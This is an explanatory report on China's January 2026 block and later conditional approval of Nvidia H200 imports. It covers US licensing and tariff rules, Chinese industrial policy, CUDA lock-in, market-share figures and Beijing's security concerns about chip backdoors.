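# Why Beijing blocked and then approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026

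## The block and the approval, December 2025 to January 2026

In mid-January 2026, the Chinese government stopped imports of the H200, an artificial intelligence (AI) chip from the American company Nvidia. About two weeks later, it reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. The United States had begun to allow such sales only that month, after years of keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. Chinese officials did not publish or explain either decision, so their motives have to be inferred from anonymous press reports, Chinese commentary and later events. By November 2026, few of the approved chips had reached the mainland.

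### The H200 and its neighbours

AI companies need chips for training and inference. Training builds a model from data, and a large model can keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks. Inference runs the finished model for users, one request after another. The industry calls the computing power available for both "compute".

The H200 does either job well. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Nvidia introduced it in 2023 and began shipping it a year later, according to Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* (8 January 2026). *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) described it as nearly the same design as a 2022 chip, with almost twice the memory. By January 2026 Nvidia was already selling the next generation, Blackwell, and preparing the one after that, Rubin. The United States still bars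 Blackwell chips from China. Bloomberg noted that the Trump administration cited the H200's 18-month lag behind Nvidia's latest products as part of the case for selling it.

The H200 delivers roughly six times the performance of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier US export rules for China. In Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), unnamed sources put the price of a module of eight H200s at about 1.5 million yuan and said the H20 module had sold for about 1.2 million. A Chinese buyer would therefore pay a quarter more per module, but only about a fifth as much per unit of computing. Chinese companies could already buy the H200 module on the grey market, but it cost over 1.75 million yuan there.

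Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers had by then produced rivals to the H20 but no equivalent of the H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C was the best-known domestic alternative, and the gap was widest in training. Software widened the gap further because programmers write most AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's platform, which runs only on Nvidia chips. A company that switches to Huawei therefore has to change its code as well as its hardware.

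### Two permissions for one sale

A lawful sale of an H200 from Nvidia to a Chinese company requires an export licence, the US government's permission to sell a controlled chip to a named Chinese buyer. It also requires an import approval, the Chinese government's permission for that company to buy the chip and bring it into China. Either government can stop the sale without consulting the other.

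From 2022, it was Washington that blocked sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. Beijing first became the one blocking them in 2025, with the H20. The Trump administration banned that chip and then allowed it, but Beijing blocked it in practice from about August. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. DW quoted his condition that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". Trump added that he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively". Fortune (2025) reported that the offer excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips.

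*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the post into regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released the rule on 13 January, and it took effect two days later. The bureau had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban. Now it would judge them case by case, but Nvidia still had to apply, and the bureau could still refuse.

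The new policy covers chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and "total processing performance". Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 falls below both limits, and so does the MI325X, a competing chip from the American company AMD.

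An applicant must certify that American customers will not wait longer for any of its advanced chips because of the Chinese sales, and that the exports will not draw factory capacity away from production for the United States. The Chinese buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access, and must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do, the applicant must list the intended remote users in China and several other countries. The applicant must also verify that nobody will pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's authorisation.

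There is also a cap on volume. The total processing performance of a product that a company exports to China may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, since the product first went on sale in the country. For a single model like the H200, this amounts to a limit on the number of chips, so Nvidia would need to have sold 4 million H200s in the United States to send 2 million to China.

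The last condition is testing, which is tied to the 25% charge. Before export, a laboratory headquartered in the United States and with no stake in the deal must test a sample of each batch on American soil to confirm the chips' specifications. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so every chip bound for China must first go to the United States. Shipping directly from Taiwan does not avoid this requirement, because shipments from abroad still face the presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) pointed out.

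On 14 January Trump signed the proclamation that raises revenue from the chips' detour through the United States. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* puts a 25% tariff on chips of this class when they enter the country. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and other listed domestic uses, and it rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when goods leave the country again. The tariff therefore falls mostly on chips bound for foreign buyers. If American customs valued an H200 at its reported price of $27,000, the tariff would be $6,750 a chip.

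The route is roundabout for legal reasons. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees in connection with licence applications. An import tariff is on its face neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether courts would accept the distinction, since many of the chips would enter the United States only because the bureau requires testing there. It also doubts that anyone with standing would want to sue. A chip seller that won such a case might lose its licences.

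### From the first pause to the approval

Signs of Chinese hesitation appeared before the American rule. On 7 January The Information, a technology news site, reported that Beijing had asked some companies that week to halt their H200 orders while officials decided on terms. One aim, according to Reuters' *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips* (2026), was to discourage companies from stockpiling. But the next day, Bloomberg's sources said Chinese officials were preparing to approve some imports before the end of March, for selected commercial uses. The armed forces, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises would not be allowed to use the chip unless officials made an exception for them.

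Beijing took a harder line the following week. On 13 January, The Information reported in *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances* that officials had told some companies they would approve purchases only under special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. Companies were to buy when "necessary", a term officials did not define. Reuters repeated The Information's description of the directive as "deliberately vague".

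Reuters reported on 14 January that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. On 13 January, the day the Commerce Department released its rule, officials had also summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this might change. Together, these instructions make up the January block. Reuters could not establish whether they covered orders that companies had already placed.

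The block was probably pre-emptive. The American rule did not take effect until 15 January, so few if any H200s could have been in transit under it when customs acted. The block's first visible effect was on Nvidia's supply chain. The Financial Times reported on 16 January that makers of H200 parts, including printed circuit boards, had paused production. They had been working around the clock for deliveries that might have begun in March, according to Report.az's account of the story, *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Reuters could not verify the halt (*Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*, 2026).

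A week later, on 23 January, Bloomberg reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle (*China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, 2026, republished by Advisor Perspectives). The three companies could now discuss with officials how many chips they needed. Bloomberg said this contradicted recent reports of a block. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived in Shanghai the same day for the company's annual celebrations with its Chinese staff.

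On 28 January, Reuters reported that Beijing had given the same three companies permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, on conditions that officials had yet to settle. Other firms were waiting for later rounds of approval. One source said the approvals had come during Huang's visit. Two days later, Reuters reported that a fourth company, the AI developer DeepSeek, had also received conditional approval. The Standard carried that report as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

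Huang would not confirm any of it. In Taipei on 29 January he said that Nvidia was still waiting for the Chinese government to decide and had received no orders from China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). He also said that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised". Business Recorder, in *Nvidia's CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), reported this as a Chinese licence, but he may have meant the American one, because he then said he hoped that the Chinese government would "also" allow the sale. His account and the Reuters report can both be true, because Beijing gave its permission to the buyers, who had no duty to tell Nvidia. One of Reuters' sources also said that customers found the terms too restrictive and were not yet turning approvals into purchase orders.

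### Two million wanted, 400,000 approved

The figures for demand go back to the Reuters report of 31 December. Two people told Reuters that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at a time when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The price was around $27,000 a chip, varying with volume. From these numbers follow the sums that most later coverage used:

| | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
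|---|---|---|
| Reported Chinese orders for 2026 | over 2,000,000 | over $54 billion |
| Nvidia's stock, December 2025 | 700,000 | $18.9 billion |
| January approval | over 400,000 | over $10.8 billion |

The approval covered about a fifth of the reported orders. Nvidia could have filled the approved orders from existing stock and had 300,000 chips left. Demand beyond that stock would have required new production, which one source said Nvidia had asked TSMC to begin in the second quarter of 2026.

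The often-repeated figure of 2 million is uncertain. The Financial Times' sources said that Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from China. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000 chips. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed the H200, which would buy about 530,000 at the module price above. If Nvidia had no Chinese orders on 29 January, as Huang said, the "orders" of December were statements of intent, not contracts. Braun noted in *H200 in China* that Nvidia also denied reports that it was asking Chinese customers to pay in advance.

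The January approval looks small compared with 2 million chips but close to what Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly requested. However, it also had to cover Tencent, and both requests were minimum figures.

### Orders without a text

The United States published its rule in the Federal Register, including the qualifications of the testing laboratory, and set out the tariff in a proclamation. Beijing published no rule and acted through informal guidance, meaning instructions that officials give to companies in meetings or calls. It had done the same in 2025, when officials urged companies to avoid the H20 and the cyberspace agency told Alibaba and others to halt orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

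Such guidance lets officials tell different companies different things, and tighten or loosen an instruction without repealing anything. A vague word like "necessary" gives them much of this flexibility. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) argues that the vagueness was likely deliberate, because it left officials free to relax the limits if Chinese AI models fell behind. Huang expected any approval to be just as informal. He told reporters on 6 January that he foresaw no press release from Beijing, and that "it's just going to be purchase orders" (Reuters, published in The Standard as *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*).

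Several agencies were involved, including the General Administration of Customs, which controls what crosses the border. Reuters' sources said the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Commerce granted the approvals. One person said the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was working out the conditions. Reuters did not identify the officials who summoned the companies on 13 January. During the month it sent questions to customs, the ministries and the planning agency, but none had answered when it published.

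Nearly everything about the Chinese side therefore rests on people whom the reader cannot identify:

| Reported | Event | Outlet | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Request to pause orders | The Information | number not given |
| 8 January | Plan to approve some imports by March | Bloomberg | number not given |
| 13 January | Purchases only in special circumstances | The Information | two |
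| 14 January | Customs instruction; meetings with companies | Reuters | three for each |
| 16 January | Parts suppliers pause production | Financial Times, via Report.az | two |
| 23 January | Approval in principle | Bloomberg, via Advisor Perspectives | number not given |
| 28 January | Approval of more than 400,000 chips | Reuters | four, and a fifth on the terms |

The evidence for both the block and the approval is fairly good. Two newsrooms reported the guidance of 13 January, and both used the word "necessary". Reuters and Bloomberg reported the approval. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) also reported it, on 29 January, saying that Alibaba, ByteDance and others could buy "several hundred thousand" chips. Some of the same people may have talked to more than one outlet, so the number of reports somewhat overstates the strength of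 the evidence.

The evidence is much weaker on how firm either decision was. The plan of 8 January to approve some imports, the "ban for now" of 14 January and the conditional permission of 28 January could be three successive policies, or one unfinished policy of which different people saw different parts. In the second case, customs would have been blocking the chips while the ministries decided who could import them.

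The sources are weakest on motive. They could describe what officials had told the companies, but they said the officials had given no reasons and had not said whether the measure was temporary. On 14 January, Reuters left the question open, writing that Beijing might want to keep the chip out so that Chinese chipmakers could flourish, might still be weighing restrictions, or might be using the chip to bargain with Washington. Later that month, Bloomberg and Reuters wrote that Beijing was putting the needs of its big internet companies first, but this was the reporters' interpretation of the approval.

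## Protecting Chinese chipmakers

The first motive that Reuters suggested, helping Chinese chipmakers, is a form of industrial policy. On this view, the H200 was a problem because it was better than Chinese chips. If Chinese companies could lawfully buy it, they would order less from Huawei, Cambricon and smaller Chinese designers, just as those firms were winning customers that Nvidia had held for years.

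### How imports could crowd out Chinese chips

The companies that wanted the H200 were the customers Chinese chipmakers most needed. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) mentioned reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had begun asking Nvidia about the chip within a week of Trump's announcement. Lim's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (2025) listed reasons besides speed for large technology companies to prefer Nvidia: better software and networking, and a wish not to rely on competitors such as Huawei. Huawei runs its own cloud business, so it competes with the cloud companies that buy its chips. If Beijing had left the choice to the large technology companies, they would probably have bought as many H200s as they could get.

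The reported orders, worth over $54 billion, were large compared with China's whole AI chip industry. Huawei was projecting $12 billion of revenue from AI chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Cambricon, the best-known Chinese AI chip designer after Huawei, took in 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. The 400,000 chips approved in January were worth more than seven times Cambricon's revenue for those nine months.

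A chipmaker that loses such orders loses the money to design its next chip and reserve factory capacity for it. It also learns much more slowly if it sells only to small or undemanding users. When a customer runs thousands of chips together for weeks, its engineers find faults that laboratory tests miss, such as failing connections between chips or operations that run slowly on a particular model. They report these faults, and the chipmaker corrects them in its software or its next design.

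Chinese commentary contains parts of this argument. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of that commentary for the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, calls crowding-out one of its clearest themes. The survey cites Economic Daily, a state newspaper, which argued that Chinese technology was moving beyond emergency substitution and noted that domestic AI chips had entered official procurement lists. It also cites an interview about the return of the H20 in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The interview held that China would escape foreign pressure through breakthroughs in chip design, manufacturing and software tools, not only by acquiring foreign chips.

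Both pieces favour domestic chips, but in Wang and Delach's summary, neither states that Nvidia's sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Wang and Delach infer this, writing that the sources are "hinting at a broader message". The commentary therefore shows that crowding-out was a respectable concern in official media, but not that the officials who summoned the technology companies on 13 January acted on it.

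Those officials could also see signs that Chinese chipmakers had benefited when Nvidia's chips were unavailable. A product manager for servers with Chinese chips told the news site The Paper that the American ban on the H20 in 2025 had created openings for local suppliers, according to GMT8 Press' *H20 Resumes Sales in China*. On 26 January 2026, two days before Reuters reported the approval, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) that three chip companies, Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, led a ranking of China's top AI companies. The ranking's chief researcher, Rupert Hoogewerf, partly credited tighter American export restrictions. If American restrictions had helped these companies, Chinese restrictions might also help them once the American ones loosened.

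Some of the would-be buyers also owned chip designers, including Alibaba, which owns T-Head, and Baidu, which owns Kunlunxin. In early 2026, while American officials were still reviewing H200 licences, Alibaba went ahead with a new T-Head chip for training and inference, the Zhenwu 810E. Every H200 in an Alibaba data centre could take the place of a T-Head chip, so Alibaba had interests both as a buyer of Nvidia's chips and as a competitor.

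### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Buying Nvidia chips also makes it harder to switch to Chinese ones later. Programmers who write for Nvidia chips use ready-made routines from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, for a model's basic operations, and they tune their code to Nvidia's hardware. To move a model to CANN, Huawei's equivalent platform, engineers have to replace the CUDA routines, rewrite whatever they tuned by hand, and check that the model still gives the same results and runs fast enough. In July 2025, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described CUDA as far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, which it called "nascent".

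A company that buys H200s in 2026 will spend the following years writing more CUDA code and training more staff to use it, which will make switching to Huawei more expensive in 2028 than in 2026. Its choice also affects other companies, because as more programmers use CUDA, the next company that chooses it will have more free tools and experienced recruits available.

Chinese sources make this argument more openly than the one about lost orders. Wang and Delach report that the People's Daily interview included a warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. They also report that the business newspaper Securities Times and The Paper described how the cost of switching from CUDA holds back Chinese rivals. Asia News Network's *Demand for Nvidia’s H20 chip lacklustre in China* reports that Xiang Ligang, head of a Chinese telecoms industry association, said Huawei's Ascend chips could match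 the H20 technically but lacked CUDA's adaptability.

Lock-in gives a government a reason to act, because companies are unlikely to switch on their own. The first company to move to CANN has to do all the work itself and finds most of the faults, which makes the move easier for those that follow. Each company therefore does best to wait, even if all of them want a Chinese alternative. A government could break the deadlock by instructing every large buyer to switch at the same time.

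It is harder to say how much another batch of H200s would deepen the lock-in. Rhodium Group wrote that Huawei was reportedly building software to translate CUDA-based models to run on Ascend chips. It compared this with Huawei's phone system, HarmonyOS, which ran Android apps until Huawei released a fully independent version in 2024. The product manager who spoke to The Paper said that most Chinese AI chips were already compatible with CUDA. If this compatibility works well, developers can later move code written for the H200 to Chinese chips with modest effort.

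The three companies in the January approval had also used CUDA for years, so new H200s would add to an already large commitment. Lock-in matters more for companies that have not yet settled on a platform. The January approval roughly followed this distinction, whether or not Beijing intended it. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from the German China research institute MERICS, reports that Beijing let a few important model developers buy the chip, while smaller companies with less urgent needs were being drawn to Chinese suppliers.

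### The American case for selling

American officials cited the same two mechanisms as reasons to sell. In July 2025, after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to "keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack", as quoted in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. He also spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to it. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said on the same channel that the United States should take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

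In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from nearly 95% to 50% (DW, 2025). That summer, Nvidia argued that if it left China, demand would shift to Chinese suppliers and help pay for their research, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Huang and Nvidia meant this as a warning to Washington, but an official in Beijing who wanted Chinese suppliers to have that demand could read it as a reason to keep Nvidia out.

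Sacks thought Beijing had drawn this conclusion. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, he told Bloomberg that selling older chips was meant to take customers from Huawei, and that the Chinese government "has figured that out". TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, which carried the Bloomberg story, noted that he was relying on an unspecified news article for the claim that China was rejecting the chip. Sacks had backed the US policy and knew its purpose first-hand, but he was guessing at Beijing's motive, a month before the block.

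The American policy gave Beijing another reason to support Huawei. Rhodium Group described it as a "sliding scale", on which Washington would allow better Nvidia chips into China as Chinese chips improved. Every advance by Huawei would give China a better domestic chip and access to better American ones. The H200 decision five months later followed this pattern. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited reporting that White House officials had been impressed by a Huawei system that links many chips together, and had relied on estimates that Huawei's output would rise to "a few million" chips in 2026.

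Chinese officials had reason to doubt these claims, because both the administration and Nvidia had motives to exaggerate how much the sale would hurt Huawei. The administration was defending the sale against critics in Congress, and Nvidia wanted the revenue. But at least some Chinese readers believed the claims. Wang and Delach describe online commenters who saw the H200 as a way for the United States to profit from old technology while making China dependent again.

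### Subsidies and procurement lists

By the time Trump made his offer, China was already subsidising data centres that used domestic chips instead of Nvidia's. Technology companies had complained to regulators that Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work, a problem that Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) dated to September, when Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips. Provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*, which cited a Financial Times report. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify.

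The central government also steered its own purchases towards Chinese chips. Its *xinchuang* programme, which replaces Western hardware and software in sensitive public systems, had concentrated on ordinary processors and databases. Before Trump announced the H200 decision, the industry ministry added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to the programme's procurement list, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*, which cites the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* reported that the list was to go to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions.

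In May 2026, two state security bodies went further and certified nine Chinese AI chips under a separate scheme, which works in practice as a catalogue for state buyers. The chips came from seven companies, including Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Hygon and MetaX. Cambricon was missing, perhaps because it had not applied. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that submitting chips for testing was voluntary.

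Bloomberg reported on 12 December 2025 that China was considering a larger programme of incentives, worth up to $70 billion, for its chip industry. Direct grants seem to matter less to Cambricon than customers do, so if policy is helping a company like this, it does so mainly by sending it buyers. In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon booked about 123 million yuan in government subsidies, about 3% of its net profit of 3.7 billion yuan, according to 李 (2026), *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*.

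These measures make the January block look like a continuation of existing policy, which is probably the best evidence for the protectionist explanation, but they do not explain why the block was so severe. The procurement lists apply to the public sector, whereas the main buyers of the H200 were private companies. The power subsidies reached private companies like Alibaba and Tencent but let them choose their own chips. Under these policies, Beijing could just as easily have let private companies buy the H200 and kept it out of state systems. MLex's *China to weigh AI gains with self-reliance, security* (2025) predicted such a two-track approach on 11 December. The consultancy Trivium China wrote the next day that officials were "struggling mightily" over whether to let the chip in at all.

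### Lutnick's testimony

The most direct official statement about Beijing's motive came from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a Senate hearing on 22 April 2026. Senator Chris Coons asked whether Nvidia had exported any H200s to China, and Lutnick replied that it had sold none so far. He said Chinese cloud companies wanted the chip, but the central government had not let them buy it because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* reports that he prefaced this explanation with "My understanding is".

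Lutnick was well placed to know whether chips had been sold, because his department issues the export licences, but he did not explain how he knew what the Chinese government was thinking. He also had an interest in blaming Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. commerce secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had announced in March that it had orders and export licences for several Chinese customers, and that licences were reportedly held up at the Commerce Department, where an under secretary was reviewing each application himself. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* cited sources who said that disagreements over terms in both countries had delayed the sales.

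Trump gave the same explanation in May, after two days of meetings with Xi in Beijing. He said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own". By then the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, and some had told Nvidia they could not go through with their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing was holding up the sales in spring 2026, but weaker evidence of why. Lutnick and Sacks had supported the sales as a way to weaken Huawei, so they were likely to see any refusal as an attempt to protect it. Their remarks also describe Beijing's position in the spring, which may have differed from its position in January.

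### Sales and market share in 2026

If Beijing wanted to protect its chipmakers, the market moved in its favour in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC estimated shipments of AI chips for Chinese data centres in that period, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main figures. The table's figures marked "about" are calculated from the market shares and a total of roughly 2 million chips.

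| Supplier | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, a drop of 44%. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, which offset no more than about half of Nvidia's decline. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

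The Nvidia figure is hard to interpret. IDC did not specify which products it covers, or whether it includes advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Nvidia is not allowed to sell these Blackwell chips to China. Other estimates are much lower. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia would have about 8% of the market in 2026 and Huawei about 50%. Huang has described Nvidia's share as essentially zero. The sources agree that Nvidia's share has fallen, but not on how far.

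Company accounts also support this. Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first nine months, and its third quarter was the best since it went public in 2020. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) attributed this to the AI boom and strong demand for Chinese chips. Hygon's revenue grew by 58% over the same period, to 15 billion yuan. MetaX, which had made a loss a year earlier, forecast a profit on revenue that had at least doubled.

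The block did not necessarily cause this growth. IDC attributed Nvidia's decline to American export restrictions, which had been pushing Chinese buyers towards domestic chips since 2022. By July, Chinese suppliers had more than half the market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

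### Do imports displace anything in a shortage?

The main objection to the crowding-out argument is that Chinese chipmakers may already sell everything they can make. If so, imported H200s would ease a shortage without taking orders from them. According to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, projected Chinese output was a fraction of domestic demand, and all Chinese AI chip companies depended on one manufacturer, SMIC. SMIC ran its factories at over 93% of capacity in 2025. In June 2026, Rui Ma of the research company Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply.

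Imports take sales from Chinese chipmakers only when they exceed the gap between the number of chips Chinese buyers want in a year and the number Chinese factories can make. Beyond that, each imported chip displaces a Chinese one. In 2025, buyers in China took about 4 million AI chips, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million. If those companies could not have made more, there was room for 2.35 million foreign chips. That would have covered the 400,000 H200s approved in January, or the 2 million that companies reportedly wanted.

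But chips differ in power, and buyers need computing power rather than a particular number of chips. Since an H200 has about six times the performance of an H20, 400,000 H200s equal 2.4 million H20s, which is about as many chips as all foreign suppliers sold in China in 2025. Two million H200s equal 12 million H20s. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the H20 is relatively strong at inference, many of the foreign chips sold in 2025 may have been stronger than the H20, and companies find uses for more compute when they can get it. Still, it suggests that a limited quota would have done Chinese chipmakers little harm, while unlimited sales might have done them a good deal. Approving 400,000 chips is therefore consistent with wanting to protect them.

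Even in a shortage, it matters which customers a Chinese chipmaker serves. Huawei might sell all its chips to local governments and state-owned companies and still learn little about training large models, because the companies that do most of this training would be using Nvidia chips. It would learn more from a sale to ByteDance than from one of the same size to a provincial data centre. CUDA lock-in also continues during a shortage, because programmers keep writing CUDA code for the H200s.

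Buyers also keep chips for years, and chipmakers have to order parts and factory capacity well before they sell anything. Cambricon aims for revenue of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). It took in less than a tenth of that in the first nine months, so most of the growth has to come in 2027 and 2028, when any H200s bought in 2026 would still be running. By the end of September, the company had paid its suppliers 3 billion yuan in advance, four times as much as at the start of the year. It would have less reason to make such commitments if it expected Beijing to open the market to Nvidia.

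Beijing may not have needed to block the H200 to sustain Huawei's platform. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to keep investing in the platform even with Nvidia chips on sale, because they had learned from three years of American restrictions to maintain an alternative.

It is also unclear whether Chinese chipmakers sell all they can make. Cambricon aimed to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but IDC's figures imply it shipped about 100,000 in the first half. If IDC counted chips the same way Cambricon did, the company was far behind its target, either because it could not get enough chips made or because it could not sell them. Its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September, more than its revenue for those nine months.

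The China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interpreted the rise as a sign that Cambricon was securing scarce supplies for future deliveries. Cambricon's advance payments to suppliers support this interpretation, but other figures fit less well with buyers competing for its chips. Customers' advance payments to Cambricon fell from 188 million yuan in June to 141 million in September, about 4% of one quarter's revenue, while the money customers owed it roughly quadrupled. In a severe shortage, buyers would probably pay early to secure their chips, although large technology companies may be able to insist on paying late.

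A breakdown of Cambricon's inventory would help to settle whether H200 imports displace Chinese chips. If the inventory is mostly parts and unfinished chips, the company is short of manufacturing capacity, and imports would have taken few of its sales in 2026. If it is mostly finished chips, the company is short of customers, and imports threaten its sales. The strongest test would be orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If they cut or postponed orders for Chinese chips after the approval in January, and restored them when the H200s failed to arrive, then imports do displace domestic chips. If their orders held steady and delivery times stayed long, the H200s would have supplemented Chinese chips. None of the three has published such figures, and neither has Huawei, the largest Chinese seller.

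## Distrust of American chips and American supply

Press reports often list "security" among Beijing's reasons for keeping the H200 out, but the word covers two different fears. One is that the chip might contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let an outsider take data from it, locate it or shut it down. The other is that Washington could let Chinese companies come to depend on the H200 and then stop the sales. These fears call for different policies, because a backdoor would do the most harm in sensitive places such as ministries and power grids, while a halt in sales would most hurt the companies that planned to buy the most chips. Both fears had already played a part in a 2025 dispute over the H20.

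### The H20 dispute of 2025

In early 2025, the H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China. On 9 April, the US government told the company that it now needed an export licence for the chip, and on 14 April that this requirement would last indefinitely, so shipments stopped. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

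In mid-July the Trump administration let H20 sales resume. Howard Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC on 15 July, in the interview where he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He called the H20 America's "fourth best" chip and said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what the Chinese could build "so they keep buying our chips", as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. Beijing hesitated even though the reversal looked like a straightforward win for China, Miller wrote in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*.

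On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors. It said manufacturers could use them to turn on cameras and microphones or to collect data and send it back. Of these risks, only data collection could apply to an AI chip in a data centre, which has no camera or microphone. The ministry suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in posts that handle secrets.

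Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the agency's statement, which contains no technical finding. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and a claim it attributed to unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law, but Geopolitechs thought it might lead to a formal cybersecurity review.

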